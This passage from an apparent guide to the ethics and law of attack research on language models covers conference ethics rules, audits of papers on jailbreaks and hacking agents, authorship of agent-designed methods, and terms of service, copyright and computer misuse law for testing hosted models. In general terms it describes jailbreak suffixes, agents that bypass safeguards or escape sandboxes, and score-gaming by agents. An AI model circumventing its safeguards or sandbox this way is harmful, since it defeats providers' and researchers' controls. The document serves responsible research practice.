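| Mitigations | Required | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Dual use or misuse | Conditional | Not listed | Conditional | Not listed |
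| Ethics board's involvement | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Coordinated disclosure | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |

All four venues can reject a paper on ethical grounds. The USENIX rules are a little more flexible than the table shows. Authors may replace the stakeholder analysis with another approach if they justify it, and may base their decision on rights instead of weighing harms. CCS refers authors whose work raises ethical questions to the USENIX requirements, so its rules are stricter than its "conditional" entries in the table suggest.

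In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) describe a separate ethics section as mandatory only at USENIX Security. Their collection of calls for papers ends in 2025, so IEEE S&P may have added the requirement for 2026. Half of the researchers they interviewed complained that such rules change from year to year. Reusing a checklist from last year's conference, or an ethics section written for another conference, is therefore risky.

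Much of the research on model internals never reaches security conferences. USENIX considers attacks such as jailbreaks and prompt injection in scope only if the work matters to the wider systems-security community, and it may reject other machine-learning papers without review. Work on model internals tends to go to machine-learning conferences like NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, or to meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). NeurIPS gives authors a checklist, and some researchers interviewed by Hantke and colleagues would like security conferences to do the same. A checklist is quick to complete and hard to forget, but open questions are needed to identify risks its designers didn't expect.

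For ACL papers, Lent and colleagues point to the general code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). They say it binds authors at major conferences but can't settle every dilemma, so researchers have to fall back on their own judgement. They compare much of the field to "gray hat" hackers, who break into systems without permission in order to improve security. The comparison is unfair to researchers who attack their own copy of a model, though it fits better when they test a hosted model without the provider's agreement.

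### What reviewers can do and when

At USENIX Security, the chairs can reject a paper before any reviewer reads it if the ethics appendix is missing, wrongly titled or inadequate. When the conference made ethics sections mandatory for 2025, many authors overlooked the new rule. Hantke and colleagues report a rejection rate of over 20% in the first round, presumably counting only rejections without full review, and attribute it mainly to missing sections. The high rate therefore seems to reflect unfamiliarity with the rule more than unethical research.

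Once review begins, any reviewer can flag a paper that raises ethical concerns. At USENIX Security, IEEE S&P and NDSS, the paper then goes to one or two members of a research ethics committee, while at CCS the chairs of each subject area handle it. Committee members send the authors questions through the submission system, such as whether they told the developer about a flaw. The members can only recommend a decision to the programme chairs, who can accept the paper, ask for changes or reject it. Chairs at some conferences have also published a disputed paper with a statement about the ethical concerns on its first page.

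USENIX Security no longer allows major revisions. Authors get at most two weeks to make changes under a reviewer's supervision, which is enough time to rewrite an explanation or send an overdue report to a developer, but not to repeat an experiment. Revisions also can't undo harm an agent has already caused to someone's system.

Reviewers also depend on what the authors tell them. One researcher told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that a reviewer can determine only whether the authors address the ethical issues in writing, not whether the research was ethical. For an experiment with an agent, reviewers could ask for the log, the list of permitted targets and the network settings, which are harder to make up than a paragraph about responsible conduct.

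Rejecting a paper does not keep its attack secret. Many attack papers first appear online as preprints, and USENIX lets authors post preprints during review. Authors can also submit a rejected paper elsewhere. One researcher told Hantke and colleagues about a paper that one leading conference rejected on ethical grounds and another accepted.

Earlier review would help more, because a group could still change its plans. In its preliminary call for 2027, USENIX tells authors to address ethical questions before they start the research. A service that gave researchers ethical advice about their papers closed because few people used it, and several senior researchers doubt that committees have time for early consultations. Other proposals would have researchers register a study's design before they begin, or have several institutions share a review board with the right expertise. An attack group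 can get some of the benefit now by writing the stakeholder analysis before the agent runs and showing it to a colleague outside the project.

### What security papers report about ethics

Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024, before any of them required an ethics section in every paper. They sorted the papers by hand according to whether they discussed ethics, mentioned an ethics board, reported a flaw or touched on one of the Menlo principles. Of these papers, 315 (27%) discussed ethics, and 270 of those had a section for it.

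Papers on human subjects were much more likely to discuss ethics. Of these 116 papers, 102 did so, compared with 213 of the other 1,038, or about a fifth. Researchers seem to discuss ethics when a review board or an established custom requires it, and attack research usually has neither.

The most common topic that the team linked to the Menlo principles was the balance of harms and benefits, which came up in only 159 papers, or 14%. Only 36 papers mentioned the Menlo Report by name. More papers, 257 in total, mentioned that the researchers had reported a vulnerability.

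Many of the 839 papers that never discussed ethics contained proofs, theory or new system designs, and reported no specific flaw. Authors may also have considered ethics without writing about it. The study excludes research that was abandoned or that reviewers rejected. Two people independently coded the first 460 papers, but only one person coded most of the rest, with a 10% spot check. Some misclassification is therefore likely, though probably not enough to change the overall findings.

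The team also interviewed 24 security researchers, who had volunteered to talk about ethics and so probably cared about it more than most. They generally weighed a project's harms against its benefits, relying heavily on instinct, experience and advice from senior colleagues. Several had dropped ideas because they couldn't find an acceptable way to test them. Those who studied human subjects usually thought about ethics while designing a project, but some who did technical work first considered it when writing up the results. That is too late if the research involves running an attack agent with network access.

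### Two audits of attack research

Lent and colleagues studied research that attacks or defends language models. They searched a large archive of ACL papers for terms such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion" together with "security", and selected 80 peer-reviewed papers, 60 from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024. They recorded whether each paper discussed ethics, dual use or misuse, whether its authors had told a vendor, and whether they had released code. They counted an ethics discussion anywhere in the paper, even without its own heading.

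The audit found that researchers had not widely adopted harm minimisation or responsible disclosure. The disclosure finding needs some care because the team coded every paper "yes" or "no", even where disclosure made no sense. An attack on a small academic model that nobody maintains counts as a "no", just like an unreported attack on a commercial product. The audit also leaves out preprints, where many attack methods appear.

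Happe and Cito audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 on agents that break into computer networks. They found 35 through a publication database and 19 by following citations of two early papers. Happe coded the papers on eleven aspects of ethics. Two AI models then coded them too, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

| What the papers reported | Share of 54 papers |
|---|---|
| At least one measure to protect the experiment, such as a sandbox | 91% |
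| That someone could misuse the work | 57% |
| Released source code | 39% |
| A separate ethics section | 37% |
| Bypassed a model's safeguards | 17% |
| A concrete measure against misuse | 15% |
| That future models could make misuse worse | 4% |

Most of the researchers had taken care that their agents did no damage in the laboratory, but far fewer had addressed the risk that other people might use the same agents to attack someone. Although 57% recognised this risk, only 15% acted on it, which Happe and Cito describe as a gap of roughly four to one.

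The size of that gap depends on what counts as acting. The 15% covers papers whose authors disclosed a flaw, restricted their code for security reasons or gave defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Including general security advice raises it to 33%. The most generous count assumes that every group that didn't release its code was trying to prevent misuse, and that every group that protected its own laboratory understood the danger to others. On that count, 70% acted and 96% understood the danger, so most of the gap disappears. This is probably too generous, since some groups may not have bothered to publish their code, but 15% probably understates how many took some precaution.

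Nine papers described deliberately bypassing a model's safeguards, usually so that it would agree to attack the target, and none reported telling the provider. Researchers who would readily report a software flaw apparently treated a jailbreak as an ordinary part of the set-up. Some may also have kept quiet because reporting it would have meant admitting that they broke the provider's usage policy. More researchers would probably report jailbreaks if providers promised not to punish them for it than if ethics sections had to include another line.

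These percentages do not describe white-box research. The agents attack computer networks, and their makers typically got around the safeguards by rewording the instructions. A laboratory that uses gradients to find attack inputs for a downloaded model faces different choices. The papers that Lent and colleagues studied are closer to that work, though few are recent. Both audits also record what authors wrote rather than what they did, and most of the papers they cover predate the 2026 rules.

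Happe and Cito doubt that those rules will close the gap, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing the danger. A group whose agent attacks an offline test system with known techniques has no new vulnerability to disclose and doesn't need an ethics board. Happe and Cito suggest that conferences also ask authors how they will control access to their code, what defenders should do about the attack, and how they expect better models to change the risks. These questions would also suit research on attacks against AI models.

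### Whether conference ethics committees have an effect

Hantke and colleagues examined 99 calls for papers, ran a keyword search of papers from 2000 to 2024, and interviewed 20 researchers. Half of the researchers were senior, and most of those had chaired conferences or committees. USENIX Security first mentioned research ethics in its call in 2013, in a single sentence. The other three leading conferences had followed by 2017, and the first ethics committees appeared in 2022, partly because of the Linux dispute.

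Almost no papers used words related to ethics until the late 2000s, but 22% did by 2024. This increase doesn't show that the rules changed anyone's conduct, because it began before the committees existed and may partly come from the growth of research on human participants, where such language was already normal.

More than half of the interviewees said that writing an ethics section made them think about their own work. One had thought harder about ethics for the 2025 USENIX conference than for any other, and now uses that analysis as a starting point. But two junior researchers said they copied text from other papers or had a language model write the section. Interviewees saw ethics committees as a useful second opinion, but worried that technical reviewers fail to flag some of the papers that need ethics review. One suggested that committees also check a random sample of papers.

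This evidence doesn't measure whether committees prevent harm, and the interviewees were probably more interested in ethics than most of their colleagues. The best-supported benefit is that the rules make some researchers consider people they would have overlooked. That could matter a good deal in attack research, because hardly anyone else asks researchers to do this. The benefit disappears if a language model writes the ethics section and nobody in the group thinks about it.

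### Who answers for a method that an agent designed

Conference rules also determine who is responsible for a paper when much of the work came from an agent. Under USENIX's *Authorship Policy* (2026), which its board approved on June 29, an author must meet three conditions:

1. The person made a substantial contribution to the idea, design or implementation.
2. The person helped write the paper or revised it critically.
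3. The person approved the final version and accepts responsibility for all of it.

An AI model cannot be an author. USENIX has no organisation-wide rule on using AI to produce a paper because the technology and researchers' opinions are still changing. It refers authors to each conference instead. For its 2026 security conference, USENIX asked only that authors who use AI act with integrity and respect the reviewers' time. It gave no instructions on how to describe an AI agent's contribution.

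People can qualify as authors even when an agent wrote the algorithms, as the Claudini project shows. USENIX's examples of a substantial contribution include designing an experiment and interpreting its results, and the team did both. Someone who only typed a request and submitted the output would have a much weaker claim. If an agent also chose the question and analysed the results, there might be no person who clearly made a substantial contribution, and the policy offers no solution for that case.

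The third condition is the most demanding for this kind of research. Authors have to answer questions about every part of the paper, including code that none of them wrote. They can't excuse an error by saying the agent made it. Somebody has to read the final code and enough of the agent's record to know whether it followed the rules of the test. A team that missed the kind of score-gaming seen in *Claudini* could publish a false claim in good faith and would still be responsible for it.

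Authors also need to find out where an agent's ideas came from. USENIX requires them to relate their paper to the earlier work they know of. In *Claudini*, most of the agents' progress came from combining published methods. An agent may present such a combination as new, and authors who don't trace its parts may take credit for another group's work.

CCS applies the ACM's authorship policy. *PoPETs 2027 AI Policy (Proposal)* (pylls, 2026), written for the privacy conference PoPETs, draws on the same policy and starts from the principle that authors keep full responsibility. It would let the chairs reject papers that break the rules and, in serious cases, report the authors to their institutions.

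These rules assign responsibility for the paper, which is narrower than responsibility for the project. USENIX does not consider general supervision of a research group or supplying equipment enough for authorship, so the professor who let an agent use the internet, or the administrator who configured the cluster, may not be an author. If the agent attacks somebody's system, the list of authors is a poor guide to who should be held responsible. A group can make responsibility clear before the run by recording who approved the agent's permissions and who was supposed to be watching it.

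## What law and contracts allow

A project can meet the requirements of an ethics board and a conference and still break a contract or a criminal law. What a researcher may do depends mostly on whose computer the attack reaches.

A doctoral student might use gradients to find an attack on an open-weight model she has downloaded. The attack adds apparently random text to a request, and the model answers instead of refusing. She may then want to know whether the same text works on another company's hosted model, because success there would strengthen her paper.

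| Where the attack runs | What mainly applies | What the student risks |
|---|---|---|
| A downloaded model on her own machine | The model's licence | Losing the right to use the model |
| A hosted model, through an ordinary account | The provider's terms of service | A ban and, in principle, a lawsuit |
| A system she has no permission to use | Computer misuse law | Prosecution and lawsuits |

Laws differ between countries, and companies often change their terms. Anyone who plans to test systems other than their own machine should talk to the university's lawyers first.

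### A downloaded model on one's own machine

Many developers release model weights under a standard open-source licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which lets people run and change the model for almost any purpose. Others write their own licence that bans certain uses, such as producing weapons instructions. It can be unclear whether such a ban applies to a researcher who makes the model produce these instructions only to measure how often it fails to refuse.

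A company may also be able to end a user's right to use its model. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta could do this even for Llama 2, an open-weight model. The Llama 2 licence also ended a user's access if they used the model's outputs in an intellectual property lawsuit.

In practice, the developer can't see what happens on the student's machine and has no account to close. Longpre and colleagues cite this as a reason Llama models were popular for attack research. The developer will probably learn of a breach only when the paper comes out. Computer misuse law hardly matters, because it punishes unauthorised access and the student is using her own computer. On a university cluster, she also has to follow the operator's rules.

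The student should read the licence, save a copy of the version she accepted and get on with the experiment.

### A hosted model through an ordinary account

The student must accept the provider's terms of service to use a hosted model, and breaking the provider's usage policy normally breaks those terms too. Anthropic and OpenAI both ban users from bypassing safeguards without permission, so sending even one of her attack strings would probably breach the contract.

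Terms of service often also ban reverse engineering and extraction, and both bans affect attack research. The ban on reverse engineering covers attempts to work out how a model is built, such as the attack that recovered the last layer of OpenAI's models. The ban on extraction covers the automatic collection of outputs, which many experiments need to measure a success rate. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 contained both bans and a separate one on bypassing its safety measures. Providers revise these terms, so the student needs to check the version in force on the day of the test.

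The usual penalty is losing the account. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most details to protect the researchers. They also found that OpenAI often enforced its policy loosely. Of the seven companies they examined, only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed any sign of an appeals process.

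The best-documented case involves Midjourney, which sells an image generator. The artist Reid Southen reported that the product could reproduce copyrighted images, and Midjourney banned him twice. He opened two more accounts and finished the project, but Midjourney banned those too and kept his subscription fees. It also changed its terms to threaten legal action or a permanent ban against users who try to infringe copyright. Another version of the terms warned them that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

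Masterkey, a study of jailbreaks, ran into similar trouble with Baidu's chatbot Ernie. Repeated failed jailbreak attempts led to suspensions, so the study included only a small test of Ernie. It reported no such problem with the chatbots it tested from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

If the student needs the same model for the rest of her doctorate, a ban can do her more harm than the loss of the subscription fee. It could also interrupt her colleagues' work if she used the laboratory's account. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who chose milder attacks or shared their results only with friends because they did not know how a company would react. These observations come from informal discussions among people who already did such work, so they don't show how common the problem is. They also leave out anyone the risk deterred completely.

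### Whether breaking the terms is a crime

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have, and it also allows civil lawsuits. For years it was unclear whether someone exceeded their access merely by breaking a website's terms. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access if they enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, but not if they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose.

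In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022) adds that the policy limits prosecutions over breaches of terms of service but that civil liability remains possible.

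A federal prosecution of the student for typing unusual text into her own account therefore seems very unlikely. But the policy is an instruction to prosecutors, which the department can change, and it doesn't bind the states or other countries. It is also about security, and a prosecutor may not see a security flaw when a researcher gets a model to write racist abuse, even though the safeguard has failed. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* identifies this as a general gap in the protection of AI research. In late 2024, the department was looking at ways to protect people who report AI flaws.

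Companies can still allege hacking in a dispute. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. The newspaper was an opponent in court rather than an academic, so the case is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a doctoral student.

### The copyright decision of 2024

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. The software behind a hosted model is normally copyrighted, so researchers worried that bypassing the model's safeguards might break this law. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and in 2024 it considered one for research into the trustworthiness of AI systems. The Justice Department and members of Congress had written in support of legal protection for such research.

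In its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the U.S. Copyright Office recommended against the exemption, mainly because it thought researchers didn't need it. The Office explained that a lock under section 1201 requires something from the user, such as a password, before it gives access. Filters and refusal training don't work that way, since countless ordinary prompts get an answer. The Office also saw no evidence that a system processes a jailbreak prompt differently from any other prompt or that the prompt disables anything.

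The student's attack uses strings of seemingly random text, which the Office called the closest example to traditional circumvention. But the Office thought that even these strings may not bypass a model's training any more than a cleverly worded prompt does. Researchers had already tried such strings on ChatGPT, Claude 2 and Bard, and the Office found no sign that the researchers had faced adverse consequences.

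The Office reached similar conclusions about fine-tuning away a model's safeguards, opening a new account after a ban and getting around limits on how fast a user can send requests. It asked for evidence that section 1201 itself had stopped any research, and supporters of the exemption had no concrete example. It was not persuaded by the claim of Longpre and colleagues that account bans quickly cost researchers hundreds of dollars, because they had cited nothing to support it.

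The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another US agency, agreed on most points but still wanted an exemption. It argued that section 1201 would apply if a researcher used a jailbreak to obtain a model's system prompt, the provider's hidden instructions, because the developer had trained the model not to reveal them. The Copyright Office disagreed, and also worried that an exemption would imply that everyone not covered was breaking the law.

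Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office told IPWatchdog (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024) that the decision to deny an exemption was not a judgement on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201". A researcher threatened under section 1201 can cite the Office's reasoning, but this offers less protection than an exemption because a court could disagree. The analysis concerned hosted systems and does not affect contracts or the computer fraud law. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy adds that breaking encryption for AI research that isn't about security probably still violates section 1201.

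According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), petitions were due by August 24, 2026, and the Office published its proposals on October 28. The Office intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which needs further review. If the Librarian of Congress agrees, the exemption for good-faith security research will continue until October 2030.

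The Office has also sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until December 7, 2026, to comment and opponents until February 22, 2027, with replies due on March 22. Anyone who wants protection for AI testing can check the October notice for a suitable class before the December deadline.

### Reaching a system without permission

The student would face much greater legal risk if she used someone else's access key, broke into the provider's servers to read a model's activations, or attacked a company's private system that runs the model. These actions are unauthorised access in the ordinary sense, and good intentions may not be a defence. The Justice Department's policy could still help, since it covers good-faith research that technically violates the law. But the system's owner could sue, and a prosecutor might doubt that someone who used a stolen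 key was trying to avoid harm.

In the United Kingdom, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access an offence, and Parliament passed it without a defence for security research. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said in December 2025 that the government was working on a defence for researchers who find and report flaws, provided they meet certain safeguards. A British research group should check whether that defence has become law before relying on it.

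A business's public chatbot is a less clear case. Anyone is allowed to type into it, but the website's terms might ban attacks, and a successful attack could disrupt the service or reveal customers' data. The student can largely avoid these problems by building a copy of the service on her own machine, or she can ask the business for permission.

An agent can also break into a system that the researcher never meant to touch. The American statute mostly requires intentional or knowing access, so a prosecutor would struggle to convict a researcher whose agent ignored a clear instruction to stay inside its sandbox. The researcher would have a weaker defense if an alert had shown what the agent was doing and they let it continue. The owner of the damaged system might also sue for negligence, which does not require intent. A written scope, a closed network and a record of who was watching would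 then help show that the researcher had taken reasonable care.

### Reporting duties and export controls

Reporting duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act began on September 11, 2026. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, manufacturers needed a working disclosure policy and had to be ready to report actively exploited flaws within 24 hours. These duties apply to makers of software and connected devices, not to people who find flaws. They concern flaws that malicious people are already using, so the student's attack on her own copy does not trigger them. If she published working code and criminals used it against a product sold in the EU, the manufacturer might have only a day to report the flaw.

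Export controls can apply without a sale, because sending controlled software to a colleague abroad may count as an export. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, added software for breaking into computers to their list. EU Regulation 2021/821 also covers such software. Happe and colleagues report that these rules hindered routine work, such as sharing flaws across borders and running international bounty programmes. Researchers, bounty platforms and large software makers protested between 2015 and 2017. The United States declined to apply the original wording, and the rule was narrowed to allow harmless security work.

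These controls fit the student's project poorly, because her method makes a model answer requests and does not break into a computer. They fit an autonomous hacking agent better. Both sets of rules generally exempt software that is already public, so sending a hacking tool privately to a colleague abroad can raise more legal questions than publishing it.

The US government has also used export controls to restrict who can use a hosted model, as it did with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a second letter, dated June 26, that exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The government lifted the controls four days later, but a laboratory with students from several countries can lose access to a hosted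 model overnight, in the middle of an experiment, whereas it would keep any weights it had already downloaded.

### What a safe harbour promises

Longpre and colleagues want AI developers to make two promises to good-faith researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, the developer would not sue them and would treat their work as authorised under the computer fraud law. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts, and would offer an appeal and restore accounts it closed by mistake.

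In return for protection, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed, avoid other people's data, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The protection would cover all outputs that a usage policy forbids, as well as ordinary security flaws.

Criminals could call themselves researchers too, so Longpre and colleagues propose that the legal promise depend on what someone actually did. Anyone who misused the findings or ignored the rules would lose the protection and have to justify themselves in court. This works for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for accounts, because a provider that sees a stream of harmful requests has to decide quickly whether to block the account. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest letting universities or non-profit organisations vouch for researchers. Each organisation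 would have its own access keys and answer for any misuse of them.

A company gives up little by making the legal promise, since known penalties have mostly been bans. The technical promise would help researchers more, but it requires staff and some trust in outsiders. A company that wants credit for supporting research can easily make only the legal promise.

Under either promise, a researcher could still face criminal prosecution or a claim by somebody else, because a company can waive only its own claims. In some countries, getting a model to produce certain images is a crime, whatever the purpose. Longpre and colleagues think governments would have to create safe harbours for such work, probably by statute.

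They also object to letting the company alone decide who acted in good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over this question, which would let a company withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings embarrassed it.

### What developers have adopted

OpenAI read an early draft of the proposal and adopted part of it before publication, extending its existing safe harbour for security research to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 banned unsolicited safety testing, so a researcher could not safely assume that the extension covered an unannounced jailbreak.

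The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, has a safety chapter for developers of the most capable models. Developers that sign this chapter agree to give independent evaluators access to their models and not to retaliate against them for testing or publishing. The evaluators must meet conditions, such as protecting user data and following the developer's disclosure procedure. This is close to what Longpre and colleagues asked for, but it is meant for evaluators whom the developer has accepted, so a student who just opens an account may not qualify.

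HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for other organisations, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, an organisation promises three things:

- It exempts good-faith research from any terms of service that would interfere with it, on a limited basis.
- It does not sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections.
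- If someone else takes legal action, it makes known on request that the researcher acted in good faith.

The statement covers only systems that the organisation owns or controls, and only research reported to it while its programme is active. A company that builds its chatbot on another developer's model cannot authorise an attack on that model. The statement also gives examples of conduct that may fall outside good faith, including demanding payment before revealing a flaw and copying a model to build a competing product.

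Organisations have to choose the AI statement separately. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, new programmes get the ordinary security version by default, and adopting either version does not change which systems a programme covers. HackerOne also advises against letting an organisation decide alone whether research was in good faith, or withdraw protection afterwards.

Adopting a safe harbour does not help much if the company's security programme still excludes jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that many programmes do, so existing safe harbours may not clearly protect people who report jailbreaks. They also point to a researcher's recent publication of six Microsoft vulnerabilities as a reminder of what can happen when companies make legal threats or break their promises to researchers. Protecting researchers is therefore in companies' own interest, since a researcher who expects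 a legal threat may publish without telling them.

### Whether the student should test the hosted model

The student could first try her strings on another company's open-weight model, which she could do without an account. This would show whether the attack transfers to a separately trained model. It would not show whether the strings get past a hosted product's filters, but she may not need to claim that in her paper.

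If it does, she should ask the provider before sending anything. Her message could describe the attack in general terms and give the number of requests, the dates and the account she plans to use. She could also offer to make the model print a harmless sentence that it would normally refuse, so that a successful attack produces nothing dangerous. The team that recovered part of OpenAI's models got permission by asking first. A bounty programme may also give permission, but its confidentiality terms could prevent her from publishing the result.

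If the provider never replies, she could publish the results from open-weight models and state that she did not test the hosted one. Or she could send the hosted model a few harmless requests from an account in her own name and accept that the provider may close the account. Sending them would still breach the contract, and she would have to defend the breach to her university and to reviewers. The case for doing so is reasonable if many people rely on the hosted model and a short test would show whether they are at risk, but weak if she only wants to add another result to her paper.

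If the provider bans her, she should appeal or stop. The Copyright Office did not think that opening a new account violates section 1201, but doing so after a ban would make it harder to argue that she acted in good faith. If the hosted model resists her strings, she should not look for another way into the provider's systems.
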